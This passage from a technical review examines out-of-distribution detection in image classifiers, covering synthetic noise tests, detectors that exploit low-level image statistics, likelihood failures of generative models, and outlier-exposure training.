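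The last row suggests that the data used in the final stage of training affects the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a ViT-B that was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K but finished its training on ImageNet-1K. With MSP, it accepted at most 0.5% of the images of any type in their main table of unit tests. The ViT-B that finished its training on almonds accepted 86% of the synthetic images. The two networks had the same basic design and pretraining collection, so the final task is the most likely cause of the difference. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the training settings and test images also differed.

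Krumpl and colleagues suggest that their uniform food photographs produce a more orderly feature space, which helps detectors based on distances and feature statistics. They measured the ratio of the separation between classes to the spread within them as 3.67 for the food images and 1.31 for ImageNet. Their explanation is plausible, but these measurements do not isolate the effect of the data, because they used ResNet18 for the food images and the larger ResNet50 for ImageNet, and the numbers of classes also differed.

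Another result from the food classifiers suggests that the task matters. Over all types of OOD image, the advantage of feature-based detectors over MSP and energy shrank as the number of classes grew. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would continue this trend. However, the largest food task also had about 30 times as many training images as the almond task, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

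The data cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking also reverses among ImageNet classifiers. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM failed four tests and MSP failed one. With BiT-m, which had the same pretraining and final task, ViM failed none and MSP failed eleven. The difference must come from the network's design or its training recipe, but these results do not show which.

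Pretraining has a large effect on the Mahalanobis score in particular. With a ViT-B, the score failed no tests after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, four tests with no extra pretraining, and between 7 and 16 with four versions pretrained to match images with captions. More pretraining data therefore does not reliably produce features that distinguish meaningless images from real ones.

Some differences between individual classifiers may be due to chance. Krumpl and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt-P three times without pretraining, changing only the random seed, and ViM's error rate had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across the runs. Bitterwolf and colleagues had only one set of weights for each classifier, so their results don't show how much the number of failed tests would vary between training runs.

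A more decisive experiment would be to train the same network on ImageNet and on the food images, with the same settings and several random seeds, and report results for each type of synthetic image separately. Training on ImageNet subsets with 7, 29 and 324 classes would show whether the number of classes matters more than the appearance of the photographs.

### Vision-language models

OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model, on images paired with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on the chosen classes. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP measures how similar the image is to each description. The highest similarity can be used directly as a detector score. Maximum concept matching (MCM) instead applies a softmax to all the similarities and then takes the highest value.

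Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both MCM and the highest similarity on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using two sizes of CLIP. MCM failed one of the 17 unit tests with the smaller model and none with the larger. The highest similarity failed 15 with the smaller model and 14 with the larger. A meaningless image can apparently match some description about as well as a photograph does. But if it matches hundreds of other descriptions almost equally well, the softmax gives no description a high probability, and MCM rejects the image.

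MCM was much less useful on photographs. It accepted 67% of NINCO images with the larger model and 80% with the smaller one, averaged over the NINCO classes. The best combination of an ImageNet classifier and a detector accepted 27.5%.

On the almond classes, MCM failed almost completely on synthetic images too, with an FPR95 of 99.4% and an AUROC of 9.6%. This means a synthetic image usually scored higher than a photograph of an almond. CLIP barely distinguished the classes, with an accuracy of 35% even after Krumpl and colleagues improved the descriptions.

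This helps explain the result. If seven descriptions all refer to almonds, a photograph of an almond matches them almost equally well, and no class gets a high probability. As an invented example, suppose the photograph's similarity is 0.30 to one description and 0.29 to the other six, while a noise image's is 0.15 to one and 0.10 to the rest. The noise image matches every description worse, but it gets a higher MCM score because the gap is larger. The softmax can therefore do harm when the classes are nearly alike, though it can help with ImageNet's varied classes.

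Training on a few labelled images improved the results. GalLop, which uses such images to adjust CLIP's descriptions, classified the almonds with 78% accuracy and accepted 66% of the synthetic images. It still accepted 98% of the unrelated photographs, so the synthetic images were easier for it to reject. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on the almond images reached 95.5% accuracy.

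## How detectors can pass by reading low-level statistics

A few lines of code can reject uniform noise without a classifier. For each image $x$, the program computes the mean neighbour difference

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} |x_i - x_j|$$

where $E$ is the set of all pairs of adjacent pixel values in the same colour channel. It uses $-D(x)$ as the score and so rejects images whose neighbouring pixels differ too much. Suppose that 95% of the ID photographs have a mean neighbour difference of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies this invented threshold to calculated values of $D$. The photograph in it has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a neighbour correlation of 0.95.

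| Image | Mean neighbour difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Binary noise | 0.50 | Reject |
| Uniform noise | 0.33 | Reject |
| Photograph with shuffled pixels | about 0.28 | Reject |
| Photograph with random phases | about 0.06 | Accept |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Random blobs | about 0.01 to 0.10 | Accept |
| Smooth noise, σ = 10 | about 0.01 | Accept |
| Black image | 0 | Accept |

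This detector has an FPR95 of 0% on uniform noise, the best possible score, even though it uses no information about any class. It would be just as likely to accept a sharp photograph of an unknown animal as one of a known animal, and it might reject a photograph of a known animal standing on gravel.

A second threshold would catch the black image by rejecting any picture whose neighbouring pixels differ too little. A third rule could reject stripes, because a striped image has no variation in one direction. With enough rules of this kind, a program could pass many of the OOD unit tests using only shortcuts, which are cues that separate the test images from ID images but have nothing to do with what the images show.

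### The simplest cue for each generator

Images from every generator differ from photographs in at least one statistic that a short program can measure. In the table, "shares" refers to the properties that the finished image has in common with photographs, before any resizing or compression.

| Generator | What it shares with photographs | What it lacks | Simplest revealing statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
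| Single colour | Possibly the colour | All variation | Zero variance |
| Uniform noise | The full brightness range | Similar neighbours, related colour channels | Mean neighbour difference |
| Faint Gaussian noise | Small neighbour differences | Similar neighbours relative to its contrast | Neighbour correlation near 0 |
| Binary noise | Almost nothing | Intermediate values | Only two values per channel |
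| Pixel permutation | The joint colour histogram | Arrangement, sloping spectrum | Neighbour correlation near 0 |
| Patch shuffle | Everything inside a patch | Overall layout | Jumps along a regular grid |
| Random blobs | Similar neighbours, sharp edges | Ordinary shading and colours | Empty histogram between 0 and 0.75 |
| Smooth noise | Similar neighbours | Fine detail | Power at high frequencies |
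| Smoothed permutation | Average colour, related colour channels | Fine detail, most of the contrast | Power at high frequencies |
| Phase randomisation | Power spectrum, related colour channels | Edges, the original histogram | Too few neighbour differences near 0 |

Phase randomisation preserves the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels almost exactly, but it raises the average absolute difference. In a photograph, most neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and a few, at the edges, differ a lot. Randomising the phases spreads the same total squared difference more evenly across the pairs. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a photograph are equal and 10% differ by 0.5. The root mean square difference is 0.158 and the mean absolute difference is 0.05. After randomisation, the differences roughly follow a bell curve, so the root mean square stays at 0.158 but the mean absolute difference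 rises to about 0.126. A detector can identify many phase-randomised images by comparing these two averages.

A better recipe could remove any one of these cues, but no recipe can match photographs in every statistic and still contain nothing recognisable, because the edges and outlines that make an object recognisable are measurable properties of the pixels. The important distinction is between detectors that respond to properties related to content and detectors that respond to side effects of the recipe.

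### How Gram-matrix detection works

The best detector of synthetic images in Krumpl and colleagues' benchmark relies on texture by design. Sastry and Oore proposed it in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, and it works with an ordinary trained classifier.

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels. A channel is a map of how strongly one filter responds at each position. Let $F$ be a table with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix of the layer is

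$$G = F F^{\top}$$

Its entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their responses. The entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions. For example, the entry is 2 if both channels have the responses (1, 0, 1, 0), but 0 if the second channel has (0, 1, 0, 1) instead.

The sum runs over all positions, so it does not record where the two filters responded, and rearranging the columns of $F$ leaves $G$ unchanged. Gram matrices therefore describe textures and repeated patterns well, and other researchers use them to copy the style of a painting onto a photograph.

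The rest of the method compares these entries with their values in training:

1. **Emphasise strong responses.** The program also computes matrices of higher order, $G^{(p)} = \left(F^{p} F^{p\top}\right)^{1/p}$, for $p$ up to 10. Here $F^p$ raises each response to the power $p$, and the root applies to each entry.
2. **Record the normal range.** For each class, it finds the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
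3. **Measure the deviation.** For a new image, it uses the ranges of the predicted class. An entry inside its range adds nothing. An entry above the maximum adds its excess divided by the maximum, and an entry below the minimum adds its shortfall divided by the minimum.
4. **Combine the layers.** It adds up the deviations in each layer, divides by that layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, and sums over the layers. An image with a large total is OOD.

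If an entry's training range is 10 to 20, a value of 15 adds 0, a value of 25 adds 0.25 and a value of 5 adds 0.5.

Higher-order Gram matrices help because many weak responses can add up to a normal-looking total. Suppose two channels both respond with 0.5 at the same sixteen positions in one image, and both respond with 2 at a single position in another. The ordinary Gram entry is 4 for both images. At order 4, the entry is 0.5 for the first image and 4 for the second.

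The Gram detector needs no OOD images for tuning. Sastry and Oore compared it with ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method, both tuned on samples from each OOD set, and it still had the highest or joint-highest detection rate in most comparisons.

### Why success on noise does not carry over to new classes

Noise pushes Gram entries far outside their training ranges. For example, if a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, its Gram entry with itself is proportional to the mean squared difference between neighbours, which is 0.00625 for the photograph in the first table and 0.167 for uniform noise. Even if the training maximum were four times the photograph's value, or 0.025, the noise would reach 6.7 times that maximum, and this one entry would add 5.7 to the total.

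Smooth noise and plain colours deviate in the other direction, but the formula limits their effect. An entry that cannot be negative can fall short of its minimum by at most 100%, so it adds at most 1. So the detector is more sensitive to too much texture than to too little, although many small shortfalls can still add up.

An unfamiliar object can have ordinary texture. Fur looks much the same on a known animal as on an unknown one, and the filters in early layers respond to small areas of it. The next table gives Sastry and Oore's FPR95 results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over a ResNet and a DenseNet. The last row uses photographs from CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset with images of the same size.

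| OOD images | MSP | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Binary noise | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Blobs | 47.1% | 0.2% |
| House numbers | 54.6% | 3.9% |
| Textures | 63.0% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 63.2% | 70.2% |

The Gram detector made almost no errors on synthetic images but did worse than MSP on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Krumpl and colleagues report the same contrast for the industrial food images, with an average error rate of 0.4% on synthetic images and 35.7% on "near-OOD" images, which show foods left out of the classifier's task.

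The CIFAR-100 comparison is flawed because some of the dataset's animals and vehicles overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, so accepting those images can be correct. But the overlap is the same for both detectors, so it cannot easily explain why the advantage over MSP disappeared.

Two further results support the view that the Gram detector depends mostly on low-level statistics. When Sastry and Oore built detectors from one block of layers at a time, the early blocks were much more informative in every combination of network and dataset. Some refinements also improved detection of distant images but worsened detection of nearby ones. For example, skipping the normalisation in step 4 lowered the average share of OOD images rejected (excluding comparisons between the two CIFAR sets) from 95.7% to 90.4%, but with the ResNet it raised the share of CIFAR-100 photographs rejected from 32.8% to 42.2%.

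The detector does use the classifier's prediction to choose the ranges. If the network labels an image "dog" but the textures don't match those of dogs, the detector can detect a mismatch that a plain texture test would miss. This could help with unfamiliar objects made of unusual materials. It helps little in rejecting static, whose entries probably fall outside the ranges of every class.

### High likelihood for simple images

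Generative models were supposed to avoid the problem, because they estimate directly how probable an image is under the training data. The usual measure is the number of bits per dimension,

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, or 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so $-B(x)$ can serve as a detector score.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this score can rank images in the wrong order. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, and it averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 on house numbers and 0.589 on images of a single colour. The gap between the first two figures is about 3,300 bits per image, so the model typically gave a house number a probability density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a CIFAR-10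 photograph.

Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not correct this. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result for a simplified Glow through the variance of the data. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

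$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c} \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_c^{\text{train}} - V_c^{\text{test}}\big)$$

where $V_c$ is the total variance of colour channel $c$ over all pixel positions, $\alpha_c$ depends on the model's weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve onto which the model maps images. The variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. Every difference is positive and every weight is squared, so the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood for almost any weights. It also predicts that fading images towards mid-grey will raise their likelihood, and it did when Nalisnick and colleagues tried it.

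Synthetic images show that variance cannot be the whole explanation. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph leaves the total variance nearly unchanged, so the formula predicts almost no change in likelihood. Faint Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a total variance of only about 2.6 per channel, so the formula predicts a very high likelihood. But the noise contains about 5.7 bits per value, and no model can use fewer than that on average, whereas Glow needs only about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues call their approximation crude.

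Another explanation is that the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a real run will contain about 600 heads, and 1,000 in a row would suggest a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low compared with that of the training data. This two-sided test can reject a plain grey image, whose likelihood, like that of 1,000 heads, is too high to be typical.

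### Likelihood and compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that an image's likelihood closely follows how well an ordinary program can compress it. They saved images from twelve datasets in three lossless formats and compared the file sizes with the likelihoods from two generative models, Glow and PixelCNN++. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78, for models trained on a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures.

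They also varied the complexity of noise by averaging uniform noise over blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and filling each block with its average. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks got larger. However, averaging also fades noise towards grey, so contrast fell along with complexity, and the variance formula predicts the same rise from the lower contrast alone. A cleaner test would fill each block with one random value, which keeps the contrast constant.

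Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the likelihood's bits from the compressed size $L(x)$, also measured in bits per dimension. With the sign chosen so that a high score means ID, the result is

$$S_{\text{comp}}(x) = L(x) - B(x)$$

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a general-purpose compressor. The compressor acts as a second probability model, which assigns each image a probability of $2^{-dL(x)}$ and is not trained on any particular subject. For example, suppose the compressor uses 5 bits per value for a photograph, 0.1 for a plain image and 8 for noise, and the trained model uses 3.5, 0.6 and 8.5 for the same images. The photograph scores 1.5 and the other two score −0.5, even though the plain image has by far the highest likelihood.

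The table gives AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The score in the second column is compressed size alone, with large files treated as OOD, so computing it requires neither a classifier nor a generative model. The score in the third is the distance of the likelihood from the training average, in either direction.

| Test images | Likelihood | Compressed size | Two-sided likelihood | Corrected score |
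|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single colour | 2.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 7.7% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
| Faces | 62.1% | 41.4% | 45.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.2% | 48.3% | 57.6% | 73.6% |

Compressed size matches every other score on uniform noise and fails completely on plain colours. A perfect result on noise is therefore no reason to prefer a detector that needs far more computation. The two-sided score detects both kinds of synthetic image almost perfectly but performs close to chance on faces and on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

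The corrected score does better on all the photographs. However, its 73.6% on CIFAR-100 photographs overstates how well it detects new classes, because it also gave 61.8% for CIFAR-10's own test images, which should be near 50%. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the two figures were 53.5% and 51.4%, so the score hardly separated new classes from old ones. The correction removes one shortcut, and both models then identify synthetic images perfectly, but they show no clear improvement in detecting unfamiliar content.

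*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects likelihoods from diffusion models, a newer design that generates images by removing noise in small steps. It proposes a similar correction.

### Why likelihood depends on neighbouring pixels

Glow belongs to a family of models called normalising flows, which turn an image into a set of random-looking numbers through a series of reversible steps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined those steps. Each one keeps some of the pixels, $x_{\text{id}}$, fixed and uses them to change the rest:

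$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\, e^{\,s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network supplies $t$ and $s$. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the $s$ values, so training favours large ones. But a large $s$ also magnifies the output, and the model assigns low probability to large outputs. The model can combine a large $s$ with a small output only if $-t$ is close to the pixels being changed, so that almost nothing remains to magnify. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the model can predict each group of pixels from the others.

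In many of these steps, the fixed and changed pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. The flow can then predict each changed pixel mostly from its immediate neighbours, which works on nearly any image with smooth areas. A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on images of clothing accurately predicted the pixels of handwritten digits. Cutting the prediction error to a tenth allows $e^s$ to be ten times as large, which raises the log-likelihood by about 3.3 bits per changed value.

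Uniform noise gets a low likelihood because a pixel's neighbours contain no information about it. In smooth noise, neighbouring pixels predict each other almost perfectly, and in blob images they do so everywhere except along the outlines. The amplitudes of an image's Fourier components determine how well neighbouring pixels predict each other on average, so this explanation also fits the experiment in which Glow's score depended on the amplitudes and hardly at all on the phases.

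The models have the capacity to separate datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. The ordinary training objective does not reward this separation, because it measures likelihood only on training images. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any reasonable model, another exists that has the same likelihood on every training image and an arbitrarily high likelihood on any finite set of other images. The model that training produces depends on the network's design.

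Adding a narrow bottleneck to the network that computes $s$ and $t$ helped somewhat. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection more by training flows on the 1,792 features that an ImageNet classifier computed for each image, instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers rejected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 100%, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 73% against house numbers. The classifier had discarded much of the pixel-level detail, so a flow trained on its features could not rely on neighbouring pixels in the same way.

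### Traces of resizing

Photographs can also contain shortcuts unrelated to their subject. Researchers often test CIFAR classifiers on larger photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, either by shrinking the whole picture or by cropping out a small piece. Sastry and Oore tested both versions of LSUN, a set of photographed scenes. The table gives FPR95 for the full Mahalanobis method.

| Network and training data | MSP, shrunk | MSP, cropped | Mahalanobis, shrunk | Mahalanobis, cropped | Gram, shrunk | Gram, cropped |
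|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 18.7% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.4% | 48.2% | 2.8% | 51.8% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 81.3% | 9.1% | 35.2% | 3.4% | 35.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 8.6% | 57.9% | 2.8% | 34.5% |

Cropping the images instead of shrinking them raised the error rates of the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors, which use early layers, by 10 to 49 percentage points. MSP showed no consistent change. The cropped and shrunken images come from the same photographed scenes, so the type of scene cannot fully explain the success of the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors on the shrunken images.

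The detector may be responding to traces of the method used to shrink the OOD images. Software that picks out single pixels instead of averaging blocks leaves jagged outlines and turns fine patterns such as brickwork into false coarse ones. If the ID photographs were shrunk with a smoother method, those traces would identify the OOD set. But shrunken and cropped images also differ in the amount of detail, because a shrunken scene may fit a whole room into an image 32 pixels across, while a crop may show only a patch of wall. Shrinking the same scenes again with proper averaging would separate the two explanations. If the error rate rose, the detector had been relying on the traces of resizing.

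### When a low-level cue is enough

An engineer who wants to catch a broken camera could reasonably accept a detector that relies on low-level statistics. A covered lens produces a picture with almost no variation, and a detector that rejects it for that reason has worked as intended. Testing the variance directly would be even better, because the test takes little compute, is predictable and does not change when someone retrains the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues designed their unit tests with camera failure in mind, and they found that detectors that work well on photographs are particularly likely to do badly on these tests. A separate check for blank frames would fix some of those failures without changing the detector.

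This reply is right for a claim that narrow. The real fault has to produce the same cue as the test image. That is doubtful for static, because sensor noise from a dark scene is much fainter than uniform noise. The cue must also be rare in good images. A variance test would reject photographs of fog, and a limit on differences between neighbouring pixels would reject photographs of gravel. This evidence doesn't support the wider claim that a detector recognises when an image contains no known object.

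A system can use both kinds of signal. Sastry and Oore subtracted the MSP score from the Gram deviation, using a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the FPR95 was 61.1% with the Gram detector alone, 26.1% with MSP alone and 27.1% with the combination. On house numbers, the combination was better than either, at 0.7% compared with 2.4% and 2.0%.

Two detectors run separately can reject more good photographs than either does alone, a problem that combining their scores into one avoids. If each rejects 5% of good photographs and they reject different ones, the system rejects 10%. Setting each threshold to accept 97.5% of good photographs keeps the total rejected to at most 5%.

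### Matching one statistic at a time

A tester can find out which cue a detector uses by comparing images that differ in as few statistics as possible. Three such comparisons span the range from pure noise to the original photograph.

| Comparison | What matches | Possible reasons for a difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise and pixel permutation | Flat spectrum, uncorrelated neighbours | Colours, contrast |
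| Pixel permutation and phase randomisation | Mean colour, contrast, channel correlation | Spectrum, neighbour correlation, shape of the histogram |
| Phase randomisation and the original photograph | Mean colour, contrast, channel correlation, spectrum | Edges and objects, shape of the histogram |

Suppose a detector accepts 0% of the noise images, 0% of the shuffled photographs and 70% of the phase-randomised ones. Unusual colours can't be the main reason it rejects the shuffled photographs, since shuffling keeps the original colours. The likely reason is their flat spectrum, because the detector accepts most of the phase-randomised images, which keep the original spectrum but have no edges. If it had rejected nearly all of those too, the tester could rule out colour and spectrum as necessary cues, but not the histogram. The variant of phase randomisation that restores the histogram can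 test for that.

The comparison is more sensitive when all the versions come from the same photographs, because the tester can then subtract the scores within each pair to remove differences between photographs. Clipping and border effects can make the versions' statistics differ, so measuring the statistics at the network's input is safer than assuming that the procedure used to make the images matched them.

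### Matching files and processing

Synthetic images and photographs should go through the same compression, resizing and rounding. Otherwise a detector could tell them apart by how the files were processed. Sampling the sizes and formats of the synthetic files from those of the in-distribution photographs, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do, achieves most of this matching.

Running in-distribution photographs through the generator's code with the scrambling step switched off tests whether the processing alone gives the detector a cue. The code still loads, crops, converts and saves each photograph as it would a synthetic image. At the usual threshold, the detector should reject about 5% of these copies. If it rejects 30%, it is responding to the processing, and the error rates for the synthetic images are unreliable.

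### Holding out whole generators

Anyone who uses synthetic images to choose a detector or its settings should report results on images made with other recipes. Held-out images from the same recipe are not enough, because they share its revealing statistic. For example, a second set of binary noise images contains the same two pixel values as the set used for tuning.

The held-out recipes should also have different cues from the ones used for tuning. Smooth noise and smoothed permutations both lack fine detail, so success on one after tuning on the other may reflect a single rule about high frequencies. Holding out an entire family, such as everything made by blurring, rules out that explanation. Sastry and Oore found that ODIN and the Mahalanobis method performed worse when tuned on deliberately altered ID images than when tuned on samples from the OOD set under test, which suggests that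 the choice of tuning data matters.

### Comparing with a classifier-free baseline

The mean neighbour difference and the compressed file size are easy to report next to the detector's results as a baseline. A good baseline rejects values that are unusually high or unusually low, because a one-sided rule fails on half of the recipes. If the baseline gets every image right, the test cannot show that the classifier contributed anything. When the baseline does no better than guessing on an image type, a good result from the detector rules out these statistics as the explanation.

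Two detectors can be equally accurate and still use different cues. A tester can check whether a detector's score rises and falls with file size among ordinary ID photographs. Serrà and colleagues' correlations across datasets are evidence of this kind. A weak correlation would suggest that the detector uses something other than file size, even if it and a detector based on file size both reject all the noise.

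### Searching for the settings that fail

A generator with fixed settings tests only one point in a range of possible images. Varying the settings at random covers more of the range, but averaging the results can still hide a narrow region where the detector fails. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for such regions directly.

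Their method describes each possible test image by a short list of settings, $z$, from which a generator $g$ produces the image $g(z)$. It then samples settings from the distribution

$$p(z) \propto e^{\,S(g(z))/T}$$

where $S$ is the detector's score, with high values meaning ID, and $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. The sampler makes random changes to the settings. It tends to move towards images that the detector accepts more confidently but sometimes moves away from them, which lets it escape from a setting that is only locally the worst. The search needs nothing from the detector except its scores.

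Yoon and colleagues searched altered photographs rather than noise recipes. They rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared the photographs, or changed their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They also searched images from a generative network trained on the OOD set. The table shows AUROC for three CIFAR-10 detectors on house numbers. CSI combines several scores from a network that learned its features without labels.

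| Detector | Ordinary test | Geometry search | Colour search | Generated-image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

The ordinary test did not distinguish between these detectors. A search over just four colour settings reduced the Mahalanobis detector's performance to chance, even though the digits remained in the pictures. Its near-perfect result had therefore depended partly on the colours of the original photographs.

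The same idea suits synthetic images because their recipes have few settings. For smoothed noise, a tester could search over average brightness, contrast, blur width and the correlation between colour channels. Ten values for each would give 10,000 combinations, few enough to try them all with a handful of images each. Unlike an attack on individual pixels, this search can only find images that the recipe could have produced.

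The more thoroughly a search covers the chosen ranges without finding a failure, the less likely it is that the detector passed only because the original settings were easy. The tester needs to fix the ranges in advance, because widening them until something fails would eventually include plain grey images in a test of noise. As with fooling images, a search does not give an error rate, so the tester also needs randomly drawn settings to estimate one.

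## Using synthetic images to train and tune detectors

Researchers also use noise and scrambled photographs before the final test. They show these images to a classifier during training, as examples of what it should be unsure about, or use them to choose a detector's settings. Synthetic images suit both purposes because they are easy to generate and require no real OOD data. However, a type of image used to train or tune a detector is no longer a fair test of it.

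### Training, tuning and testing

Training images change the network's weights. Researchers use tuning images only to choose a few settings, such as the limit at which ReAct caps each feature, by keeping the values that give the lowest error on those images. Test images change neither the weights nor the settings. *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati, 2019) describes this division for methods that train on outliers, and keeps the training outliers, synthetic tuning set and test sets separate.

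If a network trains on a type of noise and then rejects it, the result shows only that training worked. Tuning a detector on the noise gives it less information, but still favours settings that happen to suit the tuning images. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, each with an independent one in four chance of rejecting a type of noise for reasons unrelated to content. The probability that at least one setting rejects it is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%.

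Tuning a detector on one set of synthetic images and testing it on another does not make the test fully independent if the two sets have similar statistics. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned their method partly on uniform noise and tested it on Gaussian noise. The two sets have no images in common, but both have flat spectra and uncorrelated neighbouring pixels. This probably had little effect on their results because they tuned only one number.

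### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure teaches a classifier to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an image belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term decreases as the model gives a higher probability to the correct class $y$ of a training image $x$. The second term applies to an outlier $x'$ and is smallest when the model gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the paper's image experiments.

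With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has a second term of 2.03, compared with 1.10 when the probabilities are equal. The slope of this term with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so training pushes the top logit down with a strength of 0.57 and each of the other two up with a strength of 0.28. The push disappears once the probabilities are equal.

For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers were real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR, then trained each finished classifier for ten more passes through the CIFAR data, with outliers added. The table gives AUROC with MSP as the score. (Their FPR95 has a different meaning from the usual one. It is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images.)

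| Test images | CIFAR-10 classifier, before | After | CIFAR-100 classifier, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 99.6% | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| Binary noise | 79.9% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 93.0% |
| Blobs | 94.5% | 99.8% | 75.3% | 97.2% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| House numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| The other CIFAR set | 87.9% | 93.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

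Training on photographs greatly improved detection of noise and blobs, which were not in the training data. These rows are therefore much better evidence than a test on noise after training on noise. The last row is a less independent test for the CIFAR-10 classifier, because the CIFAR-100 photographs come from the same web collection as the outliers.

Training with photographs as outliers does not always make a detector reliable on synthetic images. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. AUROC rose from 48.2% to 100% on blobs and from 33.7% to 76.5% on Gaussian noise, but only from 62.0% to 65.1% on binary noise. Replacing MSP with the second term of the loss as the detector score raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise further, to 97.1%, because that score uses every class's probability,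 whereas MSP uses only the highest.

### Noise in place of real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outliers made by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD image. They give no error rates for this result. They add that Gaussian noise added to ID images fails in this way when the ID data is complex, so simple data such as handwritten digits may be an exception. Outliers from a trained image generator did slightly better, raising a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but further training with real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

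A noisy copy of a dog photograph still shows a dog. The loss trains the network to classify the original as "dog" and to give all classes equal probability for the copy. Since the two images differ only in the noise, the network has to use the noise, rather than any feature of the dog, to satisfy both terms.

The noise is also easy to measure. In a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a neighbour correlation of 0.95, the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels is 0.00625. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises this to 0.00625 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.02625, more than four times as high.

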